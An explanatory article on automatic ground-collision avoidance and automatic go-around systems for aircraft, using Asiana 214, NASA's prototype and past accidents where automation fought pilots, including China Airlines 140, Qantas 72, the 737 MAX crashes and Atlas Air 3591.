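Most of the pilots and engineers were comfortable with a high degree of automation. On a ten-level scale, 65 per cent of the pilots and 80 per cent of the engineers chose level 7 as the highest they would accept. At that level, the computer does the whole job and then tells the human what it did.

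Flying with the system seems to have changed pilots' minds about it. Eleven pilots marked on a graph how much they had trusted it and how capable they had thought it was, both when they first encountered it and after flying with it. Most began by trusting it less than they thought its capability justified, and ended close to the line where trust matches capability, though still slightly below it. Because these were the pilots' own judgments, made from memory, they show that the pilots felt their trust had become reasonable, but are not independent evidence that it had.

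### Old attitudes and new risks

Some of the early resistance came from beliefs about pilots and from funding priorities rather than from the technology. Koltai and colleagues heard the saying that controlled flight into terrain "weeds out the weak", and found that some decision-makers still believed good pilots don't crash. Some test pilots said Auto GCAS would help their colleagues but that they did not need it themselves. Combat systems also tended to get funding before safety systems, so supporters promoted Auto GCAS as both a combat system and a safety system.

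Rumours also made pilots less willing to accept the system. One claimed that it had failed in a crash, but the aircraft involved did not have it. Pilots were more willing to listen to another pilot than to a manager or an engineer, and their respect for the development team made them trust the system more before they had flown with it.

Pilots disagreed about the warning cue, the pair of converging arrowheads on their display. They liked that it let them anticipate the recovery or pull up themselves before it began, but some worried that others would use the arrowheads to judge how close to the ground they could fly. Pilots who tested the system during development generally wanted the cue off by default, while those who tested it for operational use wanted it on.

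There is only slight evidence that pilots took more risks because they expected the jet to rescue them. Three of the 15 pilots said Auto GCAS would change how they flew, and one reported flying lower more comfortably with it. Nobody in the study measured altitudes with and without the arrowheads, although Koltai and colleagues proposed a simulator experiment to do so. If pilots do take more risks for this reason, some of the saves will come from dives that would not otherwise have happened. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *F-35s begin Auto GCAS test flights* reports that Lieutenant Colonel Tucker Hamilton, who led the F-35 tests, warned pilots not to use the system as a crutch.

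These studies explain why people trusted Auto GCAS better than they show how common that trust was. The participants had helped to develop or test the system, and Koltai and colleagues acknowledge that this may have made them more positive. The researchers recommended studying operational pilots, who had no such history with the system, once it was in service. It is encouraging that Marine pilots pushed for their own version after the F-16 saves, since nobody had to persuade them to accept it.

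### Would airline crews accept one too?

Some of these lessons probably apply to airliners. Airline crews dislike false alarms as much as fighter pilots do, and they could experience automatic recoveries in a simulator before experiencing one in flight. They also know how to fly a go-around, though they seldom do.

It is less clear whether the nuisance budget would transfer to airliners. Lyons and colleagues argue that the timing rule is the same for all aircraft, because pilots already account for how sharply their own aircraft can pull up. If an airliner were descending at 11 feet per second and would lose 30 feet in a go-around, the 1.5-second rule would not let the recovery begin until about 46 feet, slightly below the height at which airliners normally cross the runway threshold. The NASA prototype, with its 50-foot margin, would act at 80 feet, about 4.6 seconds before the last moment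 when a recovery could avoid the ground.

That is three times the fighter pilots' limit of 1.5 seconds, but an airline pilot about to land short of the runway might not find it early. The fighter pilots were deliberately diving at the ground. Finding out what airline crews consider a nuisance would require repeating the experiment with them on approach.

An airliner near the runway also has much less speed to trade for height. Even if it slowed from 137 knots to its stall speed, it could gain at most about 340 feet, and drag would reduce that. Auto GCAS and ATAWS pull up without adding thrust, which would soon leave the airliner in danger of stalling.

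Airline crews would also see less proof that the system worked. An F-16 pilot can watch the recording of a colleague's jet diving at the desert and have little doubt that it would have crashed. A recording of an automatic go-around at the 500-foot gate would be less convincing, because no more than about 1 in 22,000 landings from an unstable approach ends in an accident. Nearly every crew the system interrupted would have landed without an accident, and would have good reason to call the intervention a nuisance.

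## Could an airliner abandon a bad approach by itself?

A NASA prototype has already abandoned a bad approach by itself in a simulator. It let the pilot continue until a go-around was about to become impossible, then took over the controls and climbed away. Its predictions ignored the wind and relied on knowing the aircraft's exact weight, so it was far from ready to carry passengers. Other designers would force the go-around much earlier, at the stabilized-approach gate. Either design would probably have prevented the crash of Asiana Flight 214 at San Francisco.

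### The last 35 seconds of Asiana 214

The Boeing 777 arrived from Seoul on 6 July 2013 in good visibility, with 307 people aboard. A captain who was still training on the 777 was flying, and his instructor was supervising a trainee for the first time. The radio glideslope was out of service, so the crew had to judge their descent by eye, with help from a row of lights beside the runway that change from white to red as an aircraft gets too low.

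The crew had agreed to keep their speed up for air traffic control, and by 5 miles out the aircraft was about 400 feet too high. They then had to lose height and speed together. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found in its final report, *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014), that the approach was unstable at 500 feet because the engines were at idle and the aircraft was descending at 1,200 feet per minute, when about 700 would have kept it on the right path. The speed looked exactly right at 137 knots, but it was falling fast.

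A case study by Albright reproduces the NTSB's second-by-second account, from which these figures come:

| Seconds before impact | Height | Speed | Descent rate | Events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 500 ft | 137 kt | 1,200 ft/min | Engines at idle, aircraft slightly high |
| 26 | 331 ft | 130 kt | 1,000 ft/min | Aircraft slightly low |
| 19 | 219 ft | 122 kt | 900 ft/min | All the runway lights show red |
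| 11 | 124 ft | 114 kt | 600 ft/min | A caution chime sounds |
| 7 | About 90 ft | 110 kt | Not given | The instructor says "speed" and pushes the thrust levers forward |
| 3 | 39 ft | 103 kt | 700 ft/min | Stall warning, engines at about half their full speed |
| 0 | Seawall | 106 kt | Not given | Engines at 92 per cent of full speed |

The tail broke off, and three passengers died. The NTSB's slides on the crash, *Operational Factors*, put the instructor's call and the added thrust at 90 feet. Litt and colleagues, writing before the final report, gave 125 feet.

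NTSB tests showed that a go-around started at 124 feet, 11 seconds before impact, would probably have cleared the ground. The caution chime sounded at that moment. The instructor pushed the levers forward about four seconds later. That is not a slow response to an unexpected chime, but by then it was too late for the aircraft to climb away.

### Why automatic thrust did not help

The trainee captain thought the autothrottle was holding the speed. A minute and a half before impact, he had selected an autopilot mode called flight level change, hoping to descend faster. But he had already set the target altitude to 3,000 feet in case of a go-around, so the autopilot started to climb and the autothrottle added power. An NTSB investigator quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation thought the captain had forgotten setting that altitude less than a minute earlier.

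He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. This overrode the autothrottle and put it into a mode called HOLD, which cuts power to the motors that move the levers. The levers stayed at idle, and the autothrottle's low-speed wake-up does not work in HOLD. The only sign of the change was a small label at the top of the pilots' displays, and none of the three pilots in the cockpit noticed it.

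The crew nearly restored the speed control by accident. On visual approaches, Asiana pilots had an informal habit of switching both flight directors off and then turning the instructor's or monitoring pilot's back on, but this time the instructor switched off only the trainee's. If both had been off together, even briefly, the autothrottle would have gone back to holding 137 knots.

Many of their colleagues would have made the same mistake about the autothrottle. When NTSB investigators described a similar situation to other Asiana instructors, one predicted that the autothrottle would push the levers forward again as soon as the pilot let go. A contractor who had taught Asiana pilots in the simulator since 2006 didn't learn about the gap in protection until 2012. *Mismanaged Descent* (Lacagnina, 2014) reports that research has found such misunderstandings fairly common among pilots of highly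 automated aircraft. Albright puts more weight on basic flying skill and argues that a pilot with a hand on the levers would have noticed they were at idle.

The NTSB recommended a better low-speed warning. The 777's alert was designed for cruising flight, where a crew has thousands of feet to recover. The NTSB argued that on approach the alert may need to account for airspeed, height and engine response time. In January 2018 the FAA asked an advisory group to study such alerts. NASA's engineers had already built a system that used all three quantities, but it took control instead of sounding an alert.

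### How the NASA prototype works

For each of its once-a-second predictions, the prototype's computer simulates the first 20 seconds of an immediate go-around, which takes about 0.4 seconds. Litt and colleagues kept the calculation fast by treating the aircraft as a rigid object that moves forwards, moves up or down, and pitches, but never turns or banks. Newton's laws then give three equations:

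*m* × forward acceleration = net forward force

*m* × upward acceleration = net upward force

*I* × pitch acceleration = net pitching moment

Here *m* is the aircraft's mass and *I* is its resistance to being rotated nose-up or nose-down. The forces depend on the angle of attack, the positions of the control surfaces, and the thrust. The simulated engines build up thrust gradually, as real ones do.

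A simpler formula shows why the descent rate matters so much. If an aircraft is sinking at speed *w* and the go-around gives it a steady upward acceleration *a*, it loses *w*² / 2*a* before it stops sinking. At 3,000 feet per minute, *w* is 50 feet per second. With an upward acceleration of a quarter of *g*, about 8 feet per second squared, the loss is

50² / (2 × 8) ≈ 160 feet.

At 250 feet, the predicted low point is 90 feet and the pilot keeps control. At 200 feet, the prediction falls to 40 feet, below the prototype's 50-foot floor, so the computer starts the go-around. An aircraft sinking at 1,000 feet per minute would lose only about 17 feet by the same formula, so the computer would not start a go-around until the aircraft was below 70 feet. Real losses are larger because the engines and pitch take time to respond.

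In the go-around, the computer sets full throttle, raises the nose to about 15 degrees and levels the wings. It leaves the flaps and landing gear where they are. A 777 crew would partly retract the flaps, but in NASA's simulations the aircraft lost the least height with the flaps still set for landing. In simulated go-arounds that began with the engines at idle, at a range of speeds and descent angles, the aircraft always reached its lowest point within 10 seconds.

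To allow landings, the system switches off once the aircraft is lined up with the runway, below 50 feet, and past the point about 1,000 feet before the threshold where the floor drops to zero. It stays on if the computer predicts contact with the ground. On a normal 3-degree approach, the aircraft is at about 100 feet when the floor drops and at 50 feet when it crosses the threshold.

### How much height a second costs

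An aircraft sinking at 3,000 feet per minute drops 50 feet in the second between predictions, which uses up the entire safety margin. Suppose the computer makes a prediction when the aircraft is at 211 feet and would lose 160 feet in a go-around. The predicted low point is 51 feet, just above the 50-foot margin, so the computer does not start a go-around. A second later, the aircraft is at 161 feet and the predicted low point is 1 foot. The computer now starts the go-around, but if the aircraft has sunk another 20 feet during the 0.4 seconds of calculation, it will hit the ground.

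On a normal approach, descending at 650 feet per minute, an aircraft loses only 11 feet in the same one-second gap. The danger comes from steep descents and sudden changes. If a pilot pushes the nose down just after a prediction, and the descent rate rises from 1,000 to 1,500 feet per minute within the second, the height needed to recover more than doubles, from about 17 feet to 39. The aircraft also sinks about 21 feet in that time.

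This problem should be fairly easy to reduce. The aircraft always reached its lowest point within 10 seconds, so the computer doesn't need to predict 20 seconds ahead. Litt and colleagues estimate that predicting only 8 to 10 seconds ahead and reducing the idle time between calculations would shorten the cycle by about 80 per cent. An aircraft descending at 3,000 feet per minute would then sink about 10 feet between predictions.

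### Five rejected approaches

A pilot tested the prototype in a simulator at NASA's Glenn Research Center, flying a generic twin-engine, single-aisle airliner. Each flight started 3 nautical miles from the runway that Asiana 214 had been trying to reach. The aircraft was at 1,000 feet and 135 knots, with the wheels down and the flaps fully extended. Its stall speed was about 100 knots.

Litt and colleagues describe five approaches that the system rejected. In the first, the pilot stayed high until 0.8 miles from the runway and then dived toward it. The computer took over well above the 50-foot floor because stopping such a fast descent would take a lot of height.

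In two more flights, the pilot descended steadily towards a point short of the runway, once at a suitable speed and once at a lower one. The aircraft would have lost little height in a go-around either time, so the computer waited until it was close to the floor. The first flight is a good argument for a physical trigger, because its speed and descent were steady and the only fault was that it was heading for a point short of the runway.

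On the last two approaches, the pilot let the speed fall dangerously low, much as the Asiana crew had. The computer took over higher up than in the steady descents. On one of the two, a sudden pitch-down made the recovery late.

The system also allowed the normal landings. In one, the aircraft was descending slightly faster than 1,000 feet per minute, a common limit for a stabilised approach, so a strict check at the gate might have rejected the approach. In another, the computer nearly started a needless go-around near the step in the floor.

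Part of the cause was a simplification in the calculation. The computer subtracted the predicted height loss from the aircraft's present height and compared the result with the floor at its present position, although the aircraft would keep moving forward during the go-around. At 135 knots it covers about 680 feet in three seconds, so an aircraft just outside the 1,000-foot line would reach its low point well inside it, where the floor is zero. Comparing the low point with the floor at that location should prevent some needless go-arounds without slowing the system's response to a real danger.

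These flights are good evidence that the basic idea works. We can learn little from them about how often it would fail, because Litt and colleagues published only a few examples and no rates. The pilot also knew the system was there and was trying to trigger it.

### What the prototype takes for granted

The computer used the simulated aircraft's exact mass, balance and aerodynamic forces. Airlines usually estimate the weight of passengers and bags, so a real system would have only an approximate figure. If the aircraft in the 3,000-foot-per-minute example were 5 per cent heavier than the computer assumed, the same lift would give it an upward acceleration of about 0.19 *g* instead of 0.25. It would lose roughly 205 feet instead of 160, and the extra 45 feet would use up most of the 50-foot margin. In a normal descent, the same error would add only a few feet to the height lost.

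The prediction also leaves out the wind. Suppose an aircraft is flying at an airspeed of 137 knots and the headwind suddenly drops by 15 knots. Its airspeed falls to 122 knots, and until it accelerates, its wings produce about a fifth less lift at the same angle of attack. The aircraft might then hit the ground during a go-around that the computer had predicted would clear it. Ignoring sideways motion made little difference in the tests, but Litt and colleagues expected it to matter more in a crosswind.

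The system is designed on the assumption that the pilot wants to land on the runway. This is almost always right, but a crew with two failed engines may have to land in a field or on water. Full throttle would then do nothing, and raising the nose to 15 degrees could stall the aircraft. The engineers accepted that pilots must be able to override the system in an emergency, but the research version had no override, so the pilot could not stop a go-around once it had started. The engineers suggested that the autopilot might climb to a safe height and hold it until the pilot took over again.

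In October 2014 the NASA magazine Tech Briefs described the system and invited enquiries about commercial rights.

### Forcing the go-around at the gate

A South Korean proposal would intervene much earlier. Huh and Choi (2025), in *Prevention of Unstabilized Approach Accidents by Installing an Aural Warning*, surveyed experienced Airbus A320 pilots about when an aircraft should warn the crew and go around automatically. Their answers put the height for this at 500 feet or lower, with these limits:

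| Measurement | Limit |
|---|---|
| Speed | 5 knots below target or 15 knots above |
| Descent rate | 1,200 feet per minute |
| Glideslope | One dot (a mark on the pilots' display) above or below |
| Runway centreline signal | One dot to either side |
| Bank angle | 10 degrees |
| Thrust | At idle for 5 seconds |

The design drew on only 10 senior captains, according to Lim (2025) in *Editorial for Vol. 35, No. 2*. Their experience is a sensible source for a first draft of the limits, but it can't show which limits separate dangerous approaches from harmless ones. Lim also reports a projection that the system would avert 26 per cent of accidents caused by unstable approaches. That is surprisingly modest for a system that would take the decision away from the crew, and no flight tests support it.

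Asiana 214 would have broken at least one of these limits. At 500 feet its speed was on target, its descent rate was about at the limit, and there was no glideslope signal to measure. But its thrust levers had been at idle for more than 40 seconds. If breaking any one limit were enough to trigger a go-around, the aircraft would have started one at that height, 35 seconds before the crash.

The NASA prototype would have acted about 20 seconds later. NTSB tests suggest that a go-around from 124 feet would have used nearly all of that height. Adding the 50-foot floor gives a trigger height of about 170 feet, which the aircraft passed roughly 15 seconds before impact. This estimate is rough because the height loss varies with speed and descent rate, but it suggests that the prototype would have had only about four seconds to spare. An error in the predicted engine response could have used up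 much of that time.

A gate system also has time to warn the crew first. An aircraft descending at 650 feet per minute loses about 110 feet during a ten-second warning, which is acceptable at 500 feet. If the crew then starts the go-around, the computer doesn't have to take control. The NASA system acts so late that a ten-second warning would have to come well before its trigger, when the pilot might still correct the approach.

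The NASA prototype would probably have let Pakistan International Flight 8303 land with its wheels up, because the aircraft was heading for the runway and the system doesn't check the landing gear. The Korean limits don't include the landing gear either, but the aircraft was flying fast enough to exceed them anyway.

A system that acted early would interrupt many approaches. In a paper submitted to ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, South Korea reported that its airlines had recorded 725 unstable approaches in 2010, about two a day, or 3.7 per cent of those analysed. The Korean captains' limits are looser than some airlines' rules, and crews would probably fly more carefully if they knew the aircraft would enforce them, so a real system might act less often. But most of the approaches it stopped would have ended in a normal landing, and each extra go-around carries some risk.

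The NASA prototype would interrupt far fewer crews, but it would not prevent hard or long landings. An airline could combine the two designs, for example in a system that warns the crew at the gate and takes control only at the last moment. The pilot would still decide how to handle fast and long landings, as with today's alerts.

### Predicting an unstable approach

If a computer could predict that an approach would be unstable, the crew might be able to fix it before reaching the gate. SafeTeam, an EU-funded research project, built an assistant to make this prediction. The assistant shows a yellow "STABILIZE" message on the pilot's main display and leaves the flying to the crew.

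The prediction comes from a machine-learning model trained on recorded Airbus A320-family flights. The model uses measurements such as speed, height, weight, wind, flap setting and how much the aircraft has been pitching and rolling. It makes the prediction when the aircraft is 4 nautical miles from the runway. On a normal approach at 140 knots, that is about 25 seconds before the aircraft reaches 1,000 feet, so the crew has a little time to slow down or extend the flaps.

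On recorded flights that the developers had held back for testing, 85 per cent of the model's warnings were correct, but it caught only 53 per cent of the unstable approaches. It did worse when the researchers recreated 88 unstable approaches from another airline in their simulator, catching only 21 of them. They could not tell whether the change of airline, airport or aircraft caused the drop. The simulator flew like a Dornier 728, a smaller jet with a lower approach speed than the A320, so they adjusted the speed reading and made the model quicker to warn.

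Beller, Bjurling and colleagues then tested the assistant with five pilots from three airlines (*Human-machine collaboration in destabilized approaches*, 2025). The pilots flew approaches to Munich, some with the assistant's message available and some without. To make the approaches harder, a simulated controller sometimes told them to hold 150 knots until 4 miles out, or turned them towards the runway only about 6 miles from it. The pilots said situations like the late turn happened to them in normal flying.

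Of the 24 approaches, eight were unstable, seven of them because the aircraft was outside the speed limits. The pilots went around once. The model produced two warnings, one correct and one needless, so it missed seven of the eight unstable approaches. It had rated every approach, including the unstable ones, as at least 94 per cent likely to be stable.

Beller and colleagues conclude that the results support the assistant's safety benefits, especially in getting pilots to go around when they should. The flight data don't support this, because two warnings and one go-around are too few to show any effect on the pilots' decisions. The researchers acknowledge that the assistant failed to prevent avoidable unstable approaches at high speed. The trial was more useful for learning how pilots responded to the display, which most of them liked.

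Earlier models had similar trouble. SafeTeam's *Human Factors Design Principles for a Stabilised Approach Digital Assistant* (2023) reviews one that used radar tracks of more than 8,000 approaches to Newark. It identified only 4 per cent of the approaches that would be unstable below 500 feet from 10 miles out, and 17 per cent from 6 miles out. SafeTeam also doubted the data, because nearly half of the approaches counted as unstable below 1,000 feet, about ten times the usual rate.

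Some researchers have tried to predict go-arounds. *On the Statistics and Predictability of Go-Arounds* (2011) found that an alert for air traffic controllers would have to be on much of the time to catch most of them. *Real-Time Go-Around Prediction* (2024) applied neural networks to flights into New York's JFK airport, aiming to alert both pilots and controllers. These predictions could help a controller plan ahead, but they would be a poor basis for taking control from a pilot, because a model trained on what crews do will learn that they land from nearly all unstable approaches.

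Even SafeTeam's best results would not be good enough for an automatic go-around. If 300 of every 10,000 approaches are unstable, a model that detects 53 per cent of them will find 159 and miss 141. If 85 per cent of its warnings are correct, it will also give about 28 needless ones. A needless warning takes only a few seconds of the crew's attention when it is advisory. If every warning triggered a go-around, the aircraft would abandon about 28 good approaches, and the 141 undetected unstable ones would still continue.

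## What happens when the automation is wrong, or the pilot fights it?

A needless automatic go-around would usually waste some fuel and a few minutes. It could become dangerous if the computer kept acting on bad data or the crew fought it. Five airliners had accidents of this kind between 1994 and 2019, and 613 people died in four of them. None of the five had a system for abandoning a bad approach. But each began a manoeuvre its pilots did not intend, as an aircraft would in an automatic go-around, and the pilots had very little time to work out why.

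### Nagoya, 1994: pushing against a go-around

On 26 April 1994 the first officer of China Airlines Flight 140, an Airbus A300, was flying by hand towards Nagoya in Japan, at night and in good visibility. At about 1,070 feet he moved the go-around lever by accident. The lever is just below the knob of the thrust lever, and pilots operate it with the same finger movement they use to reduce thrust. The engines sped up, and the aircraft levelled off above the approach path.

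The captain noticed within seconds and told the first officer to "disengage it". The crew could have accepted the go-around, but they wanted to land, so the first officer pushed the control wheel forward to descend back to the approach path. Thirteen seconds after he touched the lever, one of the pilots engaged both autopilots, perhaps expecting them to resume the approach. Japan's Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission could not determine which pilot it was (*Aircraft Accident Investigation Report 96-5*, 1996). Because the aircraft was still in go-around mode, the autopilots began to fly a climb.

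An A300 has two ways to change its pitch. The control wheel moves the elevators, which are hinged surfaces at the back of the tail. The whole horizontal tail (the stabiliser) can also tilt slowly, so that the pilot or autopilot does not have to hold the elevators off-centre for long. Tilting it is called trimming. The stabiliser and elevators together have about three times the area of the elevators alone, so tilting the stabiliser by one degree affects pitch considerably more than moving the elevators by one degree.

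The first officer pushed the wheel, which overpowered the autopilots' control of the elevators but not of the stabiliser. The autopilots responded to the low nose by trimming it up. In about 18 seconds, the stabiliser went from 5.3 degrees nose-up to 12.3, close to its limit. If one degree of stabiliser has the effect of two degrees of elevator, the first officer would have needed 14 degrees of nose-down elevator to cancel the extra 7 degrees of trim. He pressed the trim switch on the wheel three times, but the switch does nothing while an autopilot is on.

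The first officer disconnected the autopilots at about 700 feet, which left the stabiliser where it was. Two seconds later he told the captain, "I still cannot push it down." The aircraft kept slowing until its angle of attack set off alpha floor, the function that adds full thrust near the stall. The thrust pushed the nose up further. The captain took control, held the wheel fully forward and pulled the thrust back, then gave up on landing and added go-around thrust. The nose rose to 52 degrees and the aircraft stalled. It hit the ground 100 seconds after the first officer had touched the lever, killing 264 of the 271 people aboard.

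The captain had warned the first officer twice more that they were in go-around mode. They seem to have tried to leave it by pressing the button for landing mode, but this had no effect because a pilot had to select other modes first. The captain may not have realised that the autopilots were on. He may also have believed that a pilot could safely overpower them, as he remembered from flying the Boeing 747. The A300's manual described overpowering the autopilot as a safeguard against malfunctions but also warned pilots against doing it.

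The crew also lacked a warning that Airbus had once planned. During development, the A300-600 made a distinctive sound whenever the stabiliser kept moving, including when the autopilot moved it. The British regulator asked Airbus to reduce excessive use of the sound during automatic landings, and Airbus responded by silencing it whenever the autopilot was in command. This got rid of a nuisance alert, but the sound would probably have drawn the crew's attention to the trim.

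Airbus had already designed a fix for the conflict between pilot and autopilot. Similar incidents had occurred in 1985, 1989 and 1991. After the first, Airbus made the autopilot disconnect if the pilot pushed or pulled the wheel with more than 15 kilograms of force, but not in go-around mode or late in an automatic landing. In June 1993 it extended the function to go-around mode above 400 feet and recommended that airlines install it. China Airlines planned to do so when its flight-control computers next needed repair, but none had needed repair by the time of the crash. The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission criticised Airbus for not making the change mandatory. French and US regulators required it within months of the accident.

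The modification would probably have saved Flight 140. But during a go-around below 400 feet, the autopilot could still trim against the pilot's push. The NTSB wanted the autopilot to disconnect at any height and in any mode if the pilot resisted it. An automatic go-around of the NASA type would nearly always begin below 400 feet, so its designers could not simply copy the A300's fix.

### Qantas 72: two spikes, 1.2 seconds apart

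Every system at Nagoya worked as designed, but on Qantas Flight 72 the computers were wrong, though the crew handled the aircraft well. On 7 October 2008, the Airbus A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth when one of its three air data units began sending false values in short bursts. The autopilot disconnected, and the crew got stall and overspeed warnings even though the aircraft wasn't close to either condition.

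Two minutes later the nose dropped to 8.4 degrees below the horizon. The captain pulled back on the sidestick immediately, but the aircraft did not respond for about two seconds, during which it fell 150 feet. It lost 690 feet before he could begin returning to his assigned altitude. Almost everyone who was not strapped in hit the ceiling. A second, weaker dive followed less than three minutes after the first. At least 119 of the 315 people aboard were hurt, 12 of them seriously.

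ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2011) traced the dives to a gap in how the flight-control computers checked angle of attack. The computers normally took the average of units 1 and 2 and compared it with unit 3. If unit 1 or 2 suddenly disagreed with the others, the computers used the last good value for 1.2 seconds, then accepted the next reading as valid. This worked for a single spike, which would be over by then, and for a lasting error, which would make the computers reject the unit. It failed if a second spike was present when the 1.2 seconds ran out.

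On Flight 72, unit 1 gave a false angle of attack of 50.6 degrees at that moment, while unit 2 gave the true value of 2.3. The computers averaged them:

(50.6 + 2.3) / 2 ≈ 26 degrees.

An angle that large means a stall, so the computers moved the elevators 10 degrees nose-down. Stall protection contributed 4 degrees, and a function that stops the nose from rising at high speed contributed 6. The sidestick had no effect on pitch for about 1.8 seconds in the first dive and 2.8 seconds in the second, until the false value faded.

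The A330 had three air data units and three primary flight-control computers, but all three computers checked the data in the same way. After the first dive, the system detected a discrepancy in the computer in charge and transferred its work to others. In the second dive, another computer made the same mistake, because backup hardware protects against broken parts but not against a bad rule that every computer follows.

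Airbus had not found the gap through analysis or testing when it developed the aircraft, and this was the only known case in over 28 million flight hours. The ATSB never found out what caused the spikes, though it could not rule out a high-energy particle striking a chip. Airbus first gave crews a procedure for switching off a faulty unit, then rewrote the checking rule so that repeated spikes could not get through. In December 2008 another Qantas A330 developed the same fault. Its crew switched off the unit within 28 seconds, and the aircraft did not dive.

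### The 737 MAX: the command that kept coming back

The Boeing 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled at high angles of attack. The FAA's *Technical Advisory Board on the Design Change to the B737 MAX* (2020) describes MCAS, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, as part of a system that improves pitch handling at certain speeds and angles of attack. Boeing did not design MCAS as a recovery system. It moved the stabiliser to lower the nose when the angle of attack was high, the flaps were up and the pilot was flying by hand.

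On 29 October 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 left Jakarta with an angle-of-attack sensor that read about 20 degrees too high. MCAS, which used only that sensor, trimmed the nose down once the flaps were up. The captain trimmed it back up with the switch on the control wheel, and five seconds after he stopped, MCAS trimmed it down again. This happened more than 20 times. The captain then handed control to the first officer, who made shorter corrections, and the aircraft dived into the sea, killing all 189 people aboard.

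The repetition mattered because small shortfalls added up. A full activation moved the stabiliser by 2.5 degrees. If the pilot reversed only *r* degrees of that each time, then after *n* activations the aircraft was out of trim by

*n* × (2.5 − *r*) degrees.

A pilot who reversed the full 2.5 degrees each time could keep flying indefinitely, but with a high workload. One who reversed only 1.5 degrees each time would be 5 degrees out of trim after five activations. Pulling the column back would not stop MCAS, because Boeing had bypassed the cut-out that stopped the trim on earlier 737s when the pilot pulled hard enough against it.

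Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed in much the same way on 10 March 2019, minutes after leaving Addis Ababa. By then Boeing had told airlines how to respond, and the crew switched off the electric trim. But the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the manual trim wheel against the force of the air on the tail. They switched the electric trim back on, and MCAS lowered the nose again. AviationPros' *FAA Finalizes its Plan for the Return of Boeing's 737 MAX* (2020) gives the combined death toll as 346.

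Boeing originally planned for MCAS to move the stabiliser by no more than 0.6 degrees. It later extended the system to lower speeds, where the tail has less effect, and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, but did not properly reassess how dangerous a mistaken activation would be. The official Indonesian report quoted in AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* found that Boeing had not examined repeated false activations. Boeing also assumed that pilots would respond to a change in flight conditions within three seconds, but the Lion Air pilots took longer. On these assumptions, it classified the failure as "major", two levels below catastrophic.

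Boeing also left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals, so the Lion Air crew did not know it existed. A different crew, with a third pilot in the cockpit, had the same trouble with the same aircraft on the previous flight. They did not know about MCAS either, but they cut off the electric trim and finished the trip. The next crew faced false speed and altitude warnings as well, and nobody had taught them to connect any of these problems with a single sensor.

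Boeing made three changes to MCAS, each of which dealt with a different part of the failure:

- MCAS now compares both angle-of-attack sensors and stays off if they disagree. With only two sensors the computer cannot tell which one is wrong, so the aircraft loses the function. That is a reasonable price, because an aircraft rarely needs MCAS.
- It activates only once for each high-angle event. In the formula above, *n* can no longer exceed 1 for a single bad reading that persists.
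- It can never move the stabiliser so far that the pilots cannot overcome it by pulling on the column.

The last two changes matter because the first could fail. If both sensors froze at the same wrong angle, they would agree, and MCAS would activate. The pilots would then have to deal with one limited nose-down command. The FAA also required pilot training on MCAS, including simulator sessions on its failures, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Boeing 737 Max to Fly Again, Clouded by Certification Concerns*. *FAA recertifies Boeing 737 MAX* (Fehrm, 2020) reported that the aircraft had been out of service for 20 months.

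### Atlas Air 3591: a dive from a healthy aircraft

On 23 February 2019, an Atlas Air Boeing 767 was carrying cargo to Houston. It was descending on autopilot through about 6,000 feet towards 3,000 when go-around mode came on. Neither pilot announced it or had any reason to want it. The first officer's wrist or watch had probably hit the switch while he was holding the nearby speed brake lever.

The engines went to high thrust and the aircraft accelerated. In cloud, that can cause the same false sense of tilting backwards that disorients pilots in some go-arounds. The inner ear cannot separate forward acceleration from gravity, so the false tilt is roughly

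angle = arctan(*a* / *g*),

where *a* is the forward acceleration. An aircraft that gains 4 knots every second accelerates at about 0.21 *g*, which feels like an extra 12 degrees of nose-up pitch. The NTSB concluded that the first officer felt the aircraft pitching up into a stall, as AIN (2020) reported. He pushed the nose down.

NTSB's *Rapid Descent and Crash into Water* found that his inputs overrode the autopilot within seconds and forced the aircraft into a steep dive. It descended at an average of more than 11,000 feet per minute and hit a shallow bay 32 seconds after go-around mode came on. The captain noticed too late to recover. All three people aboard died.

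The first officer had a history of poor performance in training and had hidden some of it from his employer. Most airline pilots would probably have looked at their instruments and seen that the aircraft was not stalling. So the crash is weak evidence of how often a surprise go-around would end this way, but it shows that one accidental press of a switch can start the sequence.

The NTSB asked the FAA to warn 757 and 767 pilots that they could hit the go-around switch by accident, but it did not ask Boeing to redesign the switch. It also asked the FAA to convene experts to study the benefits and risks of adapting the fighters' ground collision system for airliners. An automatic pull-up might well have saved Flight 3591. But the pilot had put the plane into the dive by reacting to an unexpected burst of thrust, and an automatic go-around would produce the same kind of burst.

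### Which of these causes could an automatic go-around share?

Qantas 72 and the two 737 MAX crashes began with false activations. The go-around modes at Nagoya and near Houston worked correctly, but nobody had meant to select them. Besides these two triggers, three other causes made the accidents harder to escape.

| Cause | Where it occurred | Can a designer rule it out? |
|---|---|---|
| Bad data | Qantas 72, Lion Air 610, Ethiopian 302 | No, only make it rarer |
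| Mode engaged unintentionally | China Airlines 140, Atlas Air 3591 | Yes, but the crew could be just as surprised |
| Repeated action | Lion Air 610, Ethiopian 302 | Yes, at the cost of some protection |
| Authority beyond the pilot's strength | China Airlines 140, Lion Air 610, Ethiopian 302, and Qantas 72 for a few seconds | Mostly |
| Crew not told what the system does | Lion Air 610, and partly China Airlines 140 | Yes, though training has limits |

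Any automatic recovery would depend on sensors, and comparing several of them would catch most faults. Comparison does not help when every computer receives the same wrong input. For example, if the crew enters too low a weight, a second computer using that figure will repeat the first one's error.

Designers can also make a computer act on a strange reading only if it lasts. The A330's stall protection works this way below 500 feet, acting only if a high angle of attack persists for two seconds. The ATSB found that this delay would have blocked the Qantas spikes had they occurred near the ground. But if an automatic go-around were delayed by two seconds, the aircraft would lose another 22 feet on a normal descent, and 100 feet on one of 3,000 feet per minute. A 100-foot loss is twice the NASA prototype's safety margin, though a system that acts at the 500-foot gate would have enough height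 to wait.

A false go-around has one advantage over the failures on the A330 and the MAX, because it makes the aircraft climb. The systems that failed on those aircraft were meant to prevent a stall, so their mistakes pushed the nose down. The main dangers of a false go-around are a stall, as at Nagoya, and a pilot who pushes the nose down too hard.

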